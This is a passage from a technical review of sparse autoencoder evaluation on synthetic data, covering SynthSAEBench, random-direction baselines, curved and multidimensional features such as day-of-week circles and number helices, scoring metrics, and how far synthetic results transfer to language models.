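A rough calculation suggests that Matryoshka's reconstruction, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe as poor, is about as good as it should be. The 12,288 rarest features account for about 9 of the 34 active features in an average sample. Their coefficients are slightly smaller than those of the frequent features, so they contribute about 23% of the variance. An autoencoder that reproduced the other 4,096 features exactly, and nothing else, would explain about 77%, and Matryoshka explained 78%. A design that explains much more than 77% must be hedging, which means fitting part of the rare features with latents that are needed for the frequent ones. Higher explained variance on this dataset can therefore be a sign of worse recovery.

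### How much better are supervised probes?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe on the true labels for each of the 4,096 most frequent features to see how well a linear method could detect them. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder.

The two figures cover different sets of features. The autoencoder's F1 is an average over latents, each scored on the feature it matches best. In his audit of benchmarks, Chanin assumes that autoencoders of this width learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. For Matryoshka, the two sets probably overlap a lot, because its 4,096 latents matched about 4,090 different features. For Matching Pursuit, only 83% of the matches were unique, so its average covers fewer features.

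The probes and latents differ more in their thresholds. For each probe, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 thresholds on labelled samples and kept the one with the best F1, while a latent's effective threshold comes from training for reconstruction at a chosen L0. BatchTopK's drop from 0.82 to 0.73 shows how much F1 can depend on that threshold. Tuning a threshold for each latent would probably close part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.97, so the gap doesn't measure only the quality of the latents.

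The probes show that the frequent features are easy to read linearly, even though they overlap with thousands of others. A probe has the same form as the encoder for a single latent, so a simple encoder could detect these features almost perfectly if training found the right weights.

### Matching Pursuit fits the overlap

Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but had the lowest F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with fewer dimensions producing more overlap between features. More overlap raised Matching Pursuit's explained variance and lowered its MCC and F1, while every other design explained less variance. They conclude that Matching Pursuit uses chance overlaps between directions to improve its reconstruction without learning the features.

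The reason is that the method picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits the residual. If 4,096 latents pointed in random directions, the best one would typically explain slightly less than 1% of an arbitrary vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, and about 5% in 256 dimensions. In a small space, 25 such steps can therefore remove much of an activation even if none of the chosen latents represents a feature that is present. The other designs score all latents once, so they can't choose a latent to reduce the error left by an earlier choice.

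This is also relevant to the amortisation gap, the accuracy lost by using a simple encoder. A stronger search can find better coefficients for a correct dictionary, but during training it also lets a wrong dictionary reconstruct the data well, so reconstruction error does less to move the dictionary towards the correct one.

Matching Pursuit's F1 of 0.45 probably understates its performance, because the version tested here always takes the full number of steps and F1 counts every positive value as a firing, however small. Its MCC of 0.69 was well above the L1 autoencoder's 0.60, and it had no dead latents in any setting.

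### Changing the benchmark's settings

The general pattern held under most other changes to the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper, with two children per parent and up to six levels, and lowered all the firing probabilities. Matryoshka still led on recovery and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction. Stronger correlations raised the explained variance of every design except Matryoshka and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if autoencoders mix correlated features. The number of hidden topics behind the correlations made almost no difference.

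Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature's coefficients the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10. At high values, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design, and the L1 autoencoder overtook the others on MCC. They suggest that large coefficients make a feature's direction easier to find, while small ones are hard to tell apart from interference. They don't know why L1 had the highest MCC.

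Part of the fall in F1 occurs because the generator sets negative coefficients to zero but still counts them as firings, though they add nothing to the activation. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, these make up 31% of firings, so a detector that found all the others with no false positives would have a recall of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.82.

### Independent features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. The features had no tree structure and fired independently, with 20 active on average. The autoencoders had two advantages that they lack in the benchmark, one latent per feature and an L0 equal to the true value. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

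In the first dataset, each of the 3,200 features fired in 0.625% of samples. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did not do meaningfully better. These three designs still explained about 67% of the variance.

TopK's success shows that the data contain enough information to identify the features and that training a simple encoder can find them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit of 20 latents per sample leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they didn't test this. The gap between the designs plausibly comes from training rather than from a difference in their best possible solutions. BatchTopK can adapt to the true number of active features, which varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and TopK can't. A BatchTopK autoencoder could also have used the directions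 that TopK found, but its training reached a different solution.

In the second dataset, firing probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%, with equal numbers of features at every order of magnitude. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, while all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

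These percentages are higher when one counts firings instead of features. If the recovered features are the most frequent ones, TopK's 43% account for about 99% of all firings, and the other designs' 7–9% account for between 50% and 60%. TopK would then have missed little of what happens in a typical sample. But the share of firings is a poor measure for someone looking for a rare feature, such as one that signals an unusual kind of dangerous request, because missing a rare feature barely lowers it.

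### Good reconstruction from random directions

It may seem strange that an autoencoder can explain two-thirds of the variance with only three correct latents out of 3,200. But random directions would do nearly as well. Suppose that all 3,200 latents pointed in random directions and that the 20 closest to each activation fired. Each would have a cosine of about 0.28 with the activation, simply because they are the best 20 of so many. Their errors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel in the sum. If *k* latents each have a cosine of *c* with the activation and are otherwise unrelated, their sum, multiplied by the best constant, explains a share of

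$$R^2 = \frac{k\,c^2}{1 + (k-1)\,c^2}$$

With *k* = 20 and *c* = 0.28, this is 0.63. After training, the three designs that failed reached 0.67, only slightly better than choosing among random directions.

Explained variance is a poor guide when the dictionary is large and L0 is high, because the SAE can then reconstruct well whatever its latents mean. A larger dictionary raises *c* in the formula, because the best few of many random directions are closer to any given activation, and a higher L0 raises *k*. Adding dimensions makes it harder to reconstruct well from random directions, because their cosines with the activation get smaller.

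### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the usual tests on real language models can distinguish learned directions from random ones. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, and autoencoders with 131,072 latents on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. They compared normal training with three restricted versions.

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder's columns keep their random starting directions, and everything else learns.
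- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's rows stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder's columns may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The headline comparison consists of four pairs of scores.

| Test | Normal training | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
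| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For automated description, the language model GPT-4o-mini predicted which of 100 text passages activate a latent. Half of them did, so guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps some latents' values between two words. For example, it gives "Paris" some of the values for "Tokyo" and checks that the model now outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the first fact and preserving the second.

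No restricted version achieved all four scores. For BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen version did best on reconstruction and editing but reached only 0.66 on probing. The probing score of 0.69 came from the frozen decoder, but that version explained 57% of the variance and scored 0.55 on editing. Its directions were also only partly arbitrary, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them with the same covariance as real activations, which made them favour the directions in which activations vary most.

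The version with uniformly random decoder directions tests the formula above. At an L0 of 160, the formula predicts an explained variance of 0.41 for Gemma and 0.30 for Llama. The measured values were 0.40 to 0.46 for Gemma and 0.27 to 0.29 for Llama. Choosing well among random directions therefore explains nearly all of this baseline's performance. Normal training reached 0.81 to 0.89, so it clearly learned directions that fit the activations better, whether or not they correspond to features.

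The soft-frozen decoder can still change considerably. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, including that of a real feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance in Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but it can learn to point a long way towards one. They also tried stricter limits. At a cosine of 0.95, which allows at most 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68, while the probing score stayed at 0.64.

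The claim that the restricted versions "match" normal training is also too strong for some of the tests. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 statistical comparisons for each of three measures, covering all the restricted versions, two designs and three layers. Normal training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining cases are weak evidence that restricted and normal training perform equally well. Shi and colleagues add that outside layer 12, editing scores cluster near 0.5 for both normally trained and restricted autoencoders, so only layer 12 is informative for that test.

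Even so, the gaps are small, given that these versions lack much of what training is supposed to provide. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will track any given concept by chance, and the probing test picks the best one.

They repeated the comparison with TopK on layer 12 of Gemma, and its restricted versions again did nearly as well as the normally trained one. They infer that TopK's success on synthetic data is an artefact of the simple setup. This doesn't follow, because if these tests can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, they also can't show whether TopK recovers a language model's features better than other designs do.

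### Why the two rankings differ

The following comparison includes two rough measures of difficulty, explained below.

| | SynthSAEBench-16k | Korznikov's data |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 |
| True L0 | 34 | 20 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Relations between features | Trees and correlations | None |
| Designs tested only here | L1, Matching Pursuit | TopK |
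| Main measures | MCC and F1 | Share of features with a cosine above 0.8 |
| L0 · ln(*N*/L0) | 210 | 101 |
| Typical interference, relative to a coefficient | 21% | 45% |

The two studies conflict on Matryoshka, which led in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's study but failed in the other, along with BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They don't conflict on TopK, which ranked first in the other study, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test it.

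The relations between features probably help Matryoshka in the benchmark. Its early latents have to reconstruct activations by themselves, which suits data with frequent, general features at the top of trees. Korznikov's first dataset has no general features. Its activations are made of 3,200 equally frequent, independent features, so a small group of latents that has to reconstruct them can do little except mix features together.

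Korznikov's data are also harder because they have fewer dimensions relative to the number needed. The compressed-sensing estimate of that number, L0 · ln(*N*/L0), is about 210 for the benchmark, which has 768 dimensions, and about 101 for Korznikov's data, which have 100. It was 23 for Conjecture's 2022 data, which had 256 dimensions and on which a plain L1 autoencoder succeeded. The estimate is only a rough guide because it leaves out a constant and assumes a non-linear decoder.

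Interference in a linear reading makes the difference more concrete. Suppose all active coefficients are 1, and we project each activation onto the true directions and count a feature as present if its reading exceeds 1. In Korznikov's data, this rule would count about 10 active features in an average sample, along with about 40 absent ones. In the benchmark, it would count about half of the active features and practically no absent ones. TopK still found the directions in Korznikov's first dataset almost perfectly, which is possible because a direction can be learned by averaging over thousands of samples, while a coefficient has to be read from one.

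The difference in data can't explain everything, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They kept the training settings from their own test and scored recovery with MMCS.

| Design | MMCS at L0 20 | MMCS at L0 100 | Explained variance at L0 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
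| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.77 |

Matryoshka comes last in this rerun, on the benchmark its supporters would cite. The rerun's autoencoders can't have had the same task as those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, there are four features per latent. A latent divided equally between four perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.5 with each, and no other arrangement gives a notably higher average. An MMCS of 0.64 or 0.83 over all the features is therefore impossible at that width. Either the rerun used many more latents or its average covers only some of the features.

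Training settings may also matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's starting thresholds and initial weights for synthetic data and designed their own auxiliary loss for Matryoshka's dead latents. Korznikov and colleagues reused settings from a different dataset. Nobody has yet compared TopK and Matryoshka at the same width, with settings tuned for each, on both kinds of data. Without that comparison, neither ranking is a good reason to prefer one design in general. Apart from Matryoshka, the results agree more closely on the designs both papers tested, since BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly in most of the tests.

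### Are the autoencoders to blame?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that autoencoders fail even on data in which the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly. They conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders' designs and training, not the hypothesis. This challenges a common explanation for an autoencoder's poor results on a language model, which is that the hypothesis doesn't quite hold there.

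Most of the evidence from synthetic data suggests that the information was available to the autoencoders that failed, and that their encoders were capable of using it. Linear probes could read the frequent features of SynthSAEBench-16k almost perfectly, and TopK found nearly all the features in a dataset where three other designs found almost none.

*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), a forum post by one of the benchmark's developers, describes later work on the same benchmark. The developer had the AI model Claude propose, run and write up experiments in a loop, with occasional suggestions. Within about two days, Claude had raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC to 0.84. One of its ideas came from a 2010 dictionary-learning paper. The encoder makes a first estimate of the latents, reconstructs the activation, and uses the remaining error to correct the estimate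 over a few rounds. More than three rounds made the features worse while raising explained variance, the same pattern as in Matching Pursuit.

A reader of the post reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different method, also found by AI agents. This is higher than the probes' 0.974, so the probes' score is not an upper limit. The method checks each active latent and turns it off if removing it would not noticeably worsen the reconstruction. Unlike a probe, which detects each feature separately, this check takes the other active latents into account.

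The gains may be smaller than they look. The experiments were meant to raise the score on one fixed dataset, and the developer suspects that some of the improvements help only on that dataset. Early trials on language models had mixed results.

Part of the shortfall also comes from the dictionary width that the benchmark prescribes. The developer trained a 4,096-column decoder on the true coefficients, so every latent had exactly the right value, but hedging still limited its MCC to about 0.87. Matryoshka's MCC is 0.79, so a better encoder could raise it by only about 0.08. Closing the rest of the gap to 1 would require a wider dictionary or a different training objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and consider it part of the problem to solve.

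For language models, their conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiments show that autoencoders can fail even when the hypothesis is true, so a failure on a real model is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. But they can't show that the hypothesis is true of real models, because the experimenters built it into the data. Hedging, poor training and non-linear features could all impair an autoencoder on a language model at once, and fixing the first two would leave the third. Studying the effect of non-linear features requires synthetic data in which the hypothesis is false in a known way.

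## What happens when features are not single directions?

Every dataset described so far gives each feature its own direction, but some features of trained networks lie on curves or differ from one another in magnitude instead of direction. Researchers have therefore begun to build synthetic data from small subspaces and curved shapes. An autoencoder trained on such data tends to split one feature among several latents.

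### Days and months on circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped the latents of autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral also had circles for days and months. The researchers inspected about 500 groups in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral by hand, but found little else that was clearly circular.

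Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles, since a plot alone doesn't prove it. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions about days and months, such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 day questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. Tests of other positions in the plane suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

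They also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous circle of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim dispute this reading in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). They moved the activation for a day around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them. Moving the activation halfway to the next day shifted the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size outside the plane of the circle shifted it by one to two hours.

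Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even.

If this is right, seven ordinary features could describe the days fairly well. Each would have its own direction from the centre and a coefficient that grows with certainty, and no two would be active at once. Neighbouring directions would have a cosine of about 0.6, so the features would violate the assumption of near-perpendicularity while still having one direction each. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, and that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

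### Numbers on a helix

Lee and colleagues list a related counterexample that Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025. GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition as points on a helix. A helix combines a line with a circle, so the position along its axis can represent a number's size, and the angle can represent something periodic, such as the last digit.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents years along a similar curve. They ran the model on 199 prompts that differed only in the year and plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. Most of the autoencoders they trained on this model had some latents that fired on every tenth year and others that carried information about the decade.

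### Position stored as magnitude

The most radical counterexample comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random tokens. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and update a single state vector, so the final state must contain every token and its position.

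As the smallest networks processed a sequence, they gradually closed the gates that control how much of each new token enters the state. Positions therefore shared the same directions but each had its own scale. The researchers call this an onion representation because one has to peel off the largest layer to read the next.

A one-dimensional example shows why a linear probe fails. Let two tokens *t*₁ and *t*₂ each be +1 or −1, and let the state be *h* = *t*₁ + 0.1*t*₂. The sign of *h* gives the first token. The second token is +1 when *h* is 1.1 or −0.9 and −1 when *h* is 0.9 or −1.1, so no single threshold separates the two cases. But subtracting *t*₁ from *h* leaves 0.1*t*₂, whose sign gives the second token.

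Csordás and colleagues tested this explanation by trying to replace one token in the stored sequence with another. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended output under each of three assumptions about how the state stores tokens.

| State size | A subspace per position | A subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | A magnitude per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
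| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Even the network with 64 dimensions repeated 97% of sequences correctly, so its failures in the first two columns weren't caused by losing the tokens. The search for subspaces succeeded on a control network of the same size that stored tokens differently, which makes a fault in the search a less likely explanation. Larger networks did have a subspace for each position. The onion may therefore be a solution for networks with few dimensions, and the experiment doesn't show that language models use it.

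### From directions to subspaces

These cases contradict different parts of the strong version of the hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues separate the claim that features are directions from the claim that they are one-dimensional. Circles and helices challenge only the claim that features are one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are still linear in that each lies within a small linear subspace. The onion isn't linear even in this sense, because no subspace contains the second token without also containing the first. The state is still a sum of token vectors, but a linear map can't recover the tokens from it.

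For circles and helices, a modest change to the additive formula is enough:

$$a = \sum_i S_i f_i$$

The matrix *S*ᵢ has *d*ᵢ columns, which span the subspace of feature *i*. The vector *f*ᵢ has *d*ᵢ entries that give the feature's position in that subspace, and it is zero when the feature is absent. When *d*ᵢ = 1, the formula reduces to the old one. For a day on a circle, *d*ᵢ = 2 and *f*ᵢ = (*r* cos θ, *r* sin θ), where θ identifies the day and *r* is the intensity.

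Two ordinary one-dimensional features, with coefficients cos θ and sin θ, can produce the same activations. Engels and colleagues therefore define a feature as needing several dimensions if it cannot be split into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might be. A full circle meets both conditions because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 makes the two coordinates depend on each other however one rotates the axes.

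The change reduces capacity somewhat. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the exponent in their guarantee is inversely proportional to the square of *d*ᵢ.

### What an autoencoder does to a circle

Latents can't be negative, so two latents at right angles can reach only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct the whole circle with at most two active at a time. With more latents, each can cover a shorter arc.

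The next table shows what such a tiling could achieve on a circle of radius 1 with evenly spaced latents. The middle columns assume that the two nearest latents fire with the values that reconstruct the point exactly. The last column assumes that only the nearest latent fires.

| Latents | Share of the circle on which each fires | Average L1 | Squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
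| 4 | 1/2 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1/12 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Extra latents therefore lower either the penalty or the error, but with quickly diminishing returns. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this in training in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.) Their ReLU autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into overlapping arcs, which were shorter when there were more latents. The loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew into the dozens.

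Engels and colleagues also tried data with two circles in perpendicular planes. Almost every live latent lay in one plane or the other. No single latent represented a circle, but grouping the latents by angle recovered both circles.

### Forty-eight shapes

Bhalla and colleagues built a larger test from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each, centred them on zero, scaled them to the same average size, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each sample is the sum of one random point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million samples, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents per sample.

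Their measure asks how well a small group of latents reproduces one shape. For each shape, they select the samples that contain it, and choose *n* decoder columns one at a time, always taking the one that explains most of what remains of the shape's true contribution *m*. They then keep only these latents' values and compute

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m - \hat m^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum \|m - \bar m\|^2}$$

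where *m̂*⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reconstruction from the *n* chosen latents and *m̄* the average contribution. They count a shape as captured if *R*² is near 1 when *n* equals the dimension of the shape's subspace, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere.

The score peaked when about four latents could fire per sample. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Shattering**, with few active latents: the autoencoder breaks each shape up among latents that it also uses for unrelated shapes.
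- **Capture**, at intermediate levels: a compact group of latents spans each shape's subspace.
- **Dilution**, with many active latents: several redundant latents fire for every point, and no small group accounts for the shape.

The peak is weaker evidence of capture than it seems. An average shape in this collection needs 2.6 dimensions, so four shapes need about 10.5, and four active latents can't span them all in any one sample. Only one tested setting, three active latents, lay below the peak. The target also can't be met for some shapes, because TopK keeps the largest scores, which are practically always positive with 512 latents. With non-negative values, two latents at right angles explain half the variance of a centred circle and no pair explains more than three quarters, though three latents can explain all of it. Bhalla and colleagues' theorem for capture avoids this problem by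 assuming an idealised decoder that allows negative coefficients.

The data are also easy because the shapes aren't in superposition by the criterion of Bhalla and colleagues, which requires the subspaces to have more dimensions in total than the space. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, counting one for each line segment, and the space has 128.

Their more useful result may be that one can reassemble the shapes after training. They recorded only whether each latent fired, *s* = +1 or −1, and fitted an Ising model, a model from physics for variables that influence one another in pairs:

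$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The *h*ᵢ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures whether two latents fire together more or less often than the rest of the pattern explains. Latents that span a shape together have positive couplings, and latents that divide it into separate arcs have negative ones, so a strong coupling of either sign indicates that two latents belong to the same group. On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true shapes most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active latents, and reconstructions from the groups had the right geometry for all eight kinds of shape.

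Bhalla and colleagues then examined five autoencoder designs on Llama 3.1 8B. As they kept more latents for a known curve, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the curve's dimension, which they classify as dilution. In a small comparison with three latents each for days, colours and temperature, the couplings separated the three concepts but decoder cosines did not. This casts some doubt on grouping latents by angle, although that method had found the days in GPT-2. The researchers call recovery after training unreliable, because latents that respond to several things make the couplings less clear.

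### Could curved features use up the latents?

If an autoencoder can always lower its loss by dividing a common curve more finely, it may never get to the rarer features. Michaud and colleagues turned this worry into an allocation problem. Let feature *i* occur with probability *p*ᵢ and cost *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) when *n*ᵢ latents represent it. Training then has to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

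This assumes that feature subspaces are perpendicular and that each latent serves a single feature, which rules out absorption and hedging. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, each needs only one latent, and *N* latents learn the *N* most frequent features.

For curved features, the model assumes two power laws, *p*ᵢ ∝ *i*^−(1+α) and *L*(*n*) ∝ *n*^−β. A large α means that frequencies fall quickly, and a small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. At the best allocation, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes, which gives

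$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If α is smaller than β, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to *N*. If α is larger, the exponent's magnitude exceeds 1 and the most frequent features take up a fixed share of the latents as *N* grows. The number of discovered features then grows only as *N* to the power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of discovered features about fivefold.

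One curved feature may be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was curved, with β far below α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents to represent the curve.

Whether real autoencoders are in this regime depends on two unknown numbers. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by how often they fire, and found that frequency falls with rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. They suggest this puts α between 0.5 and 0.7, but that seems to overlook the 1 in the exponent −(1+α). The measured slopes would put α between about −0.4 and −0.3, on the harmless side of the threshold. Latent frequencies may also differ from feature frequencies. Michaud and colleagues make another estimate from how language models improve with size,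 which puts α between 0.07 and 0.34, but they acknowledge that it is speculative.

To estimate β, they trained autoencoders on single shapes. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05. But when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They consider this the best argument that curved features are harmless in practice, since the circles in language models also vary in radius.

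The encoder's thresholds probably explain the difference. A latent needs a threshold to fire only on a short arc. With a threshold of 0.7, it fires within 45 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 70 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. Two opposite latents per dimension need no threshold and work at every radius. If so, the reassuring result may not hold for TopK, which has no threshold and activates the same nearest latent at any radius. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU on these shapes.

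It is unclear whether sparse autoencoders trained on real models tile a multidimensional feature with many latents. Heavy tiling should produce many latents with almost identical directions, but few latents in Gemma Scope had a very close neighbour. In an autoencoder for a vision model, a meaningful fraction of latents had one, but those could be plain duplicates.

### Points instead of directions

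Under a third assumption about how activations arise, features are regions between fixed landmark points. Bhalla and colleagues discuss this assumption, citing a 2025 proposal by Fel and colleagues based on Minkowski sums. The Minkowski sum of two shapes is the set of all points made by adding a point from one to a point from the other. In this account, each feature has its own set of landmarks and contributes a weighted average of them to the activation, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The color orange, for example, might lie between the landmarks for red and yellow. The activation is the sum of these averages for all the features present.

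Each feature needs its own set of weights. With a single set for the whole activation, every landmark would have to represent a combination of all the features present, so seven days and twelve months would need 84 landmarks instead of 19. Bhalla and colleagues leave it to future work to test autoencoders built on separate sets of weights.

### Scoring without a true direction

MMCS and MCC compare latents with true directions, but a circular feature has no true directions. An experimenter could arbitrarily choose two perpendicular axes in the circle's plane. Four latents at right angles represent the circle equally well at any rotation, but their MMCS with the chosen axes would be 1 if they lined up with the axes and 0.71 if they were at 45° to them. Twenty-four evenly spaced latents would always score at least 0.99, because one of them is always close to each axis, so the more fragmented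 solution would usually score higher.

F1 has the opposite bias. If eight latents each fire on a quarter of the circle and never when the circular feature is absent, each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. With 24 latents, F1 drops to 0.15, although the reconstruction is better.

Scores for whole groups of latents, like the restricted *R*² above, don't depend on the arbitrary axes. But they require choosing which latents form the group and how many it may contain, and Bhalla and colleagues used the true contributions to make that choice. Agreement between separately trained autoencoders, which Conjecture used as a sign of success, is also harder to interpret, since two runs can divide the same circle at different angles. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found only weak agreement between the latents of different autoencoders, but strong agreement about the geometry of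 particular curves.

The right way to score a curved feature also depends on how the data are distributed along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues sample positions evenly along each shape. If the days of the week are seven separate states, a faithful dataset would place samples only around those seven points. The correct answer would then be seven latents, one for each day, and these could again be matched to true directions.

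## How much do synthetic results say about real language models?

Synthetic data is more useful for explaining why an autoencoder fails than for predicting which design will do best on a language model. A ranking of designs can depend on how many features there are, how much they overlap and which ones fire together, and nobody knows these things for a real model. An explanation is easier to apply to a real model, because researchers can look for the suspected cause there and try removing it.

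### The argument for transfer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give two reasons to expect results on SynthSAEBench to carry over. One is the lower-bound argument, that a design which fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly has little hope when it holds only in part. The other is that the benchmark reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in autoencoders for language models:

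1. Matryoshka autoencoders do well on SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for language-model autoencoders, although they reconstruct activations poorly.
2. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct activations well but do poorly on SAEBench.
3. Latents detect concepts less accurately than supervised probes do.
4. A higher L0 gives latents higher recall and lower precision.
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

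The lower-bound argument can only rule out designs. It gives no reason to think that the winner on synthetic data will also win on a language model, so that claim depends on the five patterns. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because much simpler data would probably produce most of them. Supervised probes should beat autoencoders on almost any data, because only the probes have labels. When more latents fire, recall tends to rise and precision to fall, whatever the features are. BatchTopK and JumpReLU also performed similarly on Korznikov's features, which have no trees or correlations. Matching Pursuit reconstructs well by exploiting chance overlaps between directions, so that pattern should appear in any data with enough superposition. Only Matryoshka's success seems to depend on the trees, and Matryoshka came last when Korznikov and colleagues reran the benchmark with other training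 settings.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the benchmark's settings are partly guesses. They don't know how many features there should be, how much the features should overlap, or how strong the correlations and hierarchies should be, and they add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. They chose the overlap to match their estimate for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

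Matching that number still leaves others unmatched, such as the number of features per latent. If a language model had a billion features, an autoencoder with 65,536 latents would have about 15,000 features for each latent, compared with four in the benchmark. Interference may differ too, because it depends on how many features are active. It is typically about 21% of a coefficient in the benchmark. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it would be about 12% with 34 active features and 29% with 200, if directions are random and coefficients equal. The benchmark could therefore be easier or harder than the activations it imitates. If it is harder, a design could fail on it and still work on a language model.

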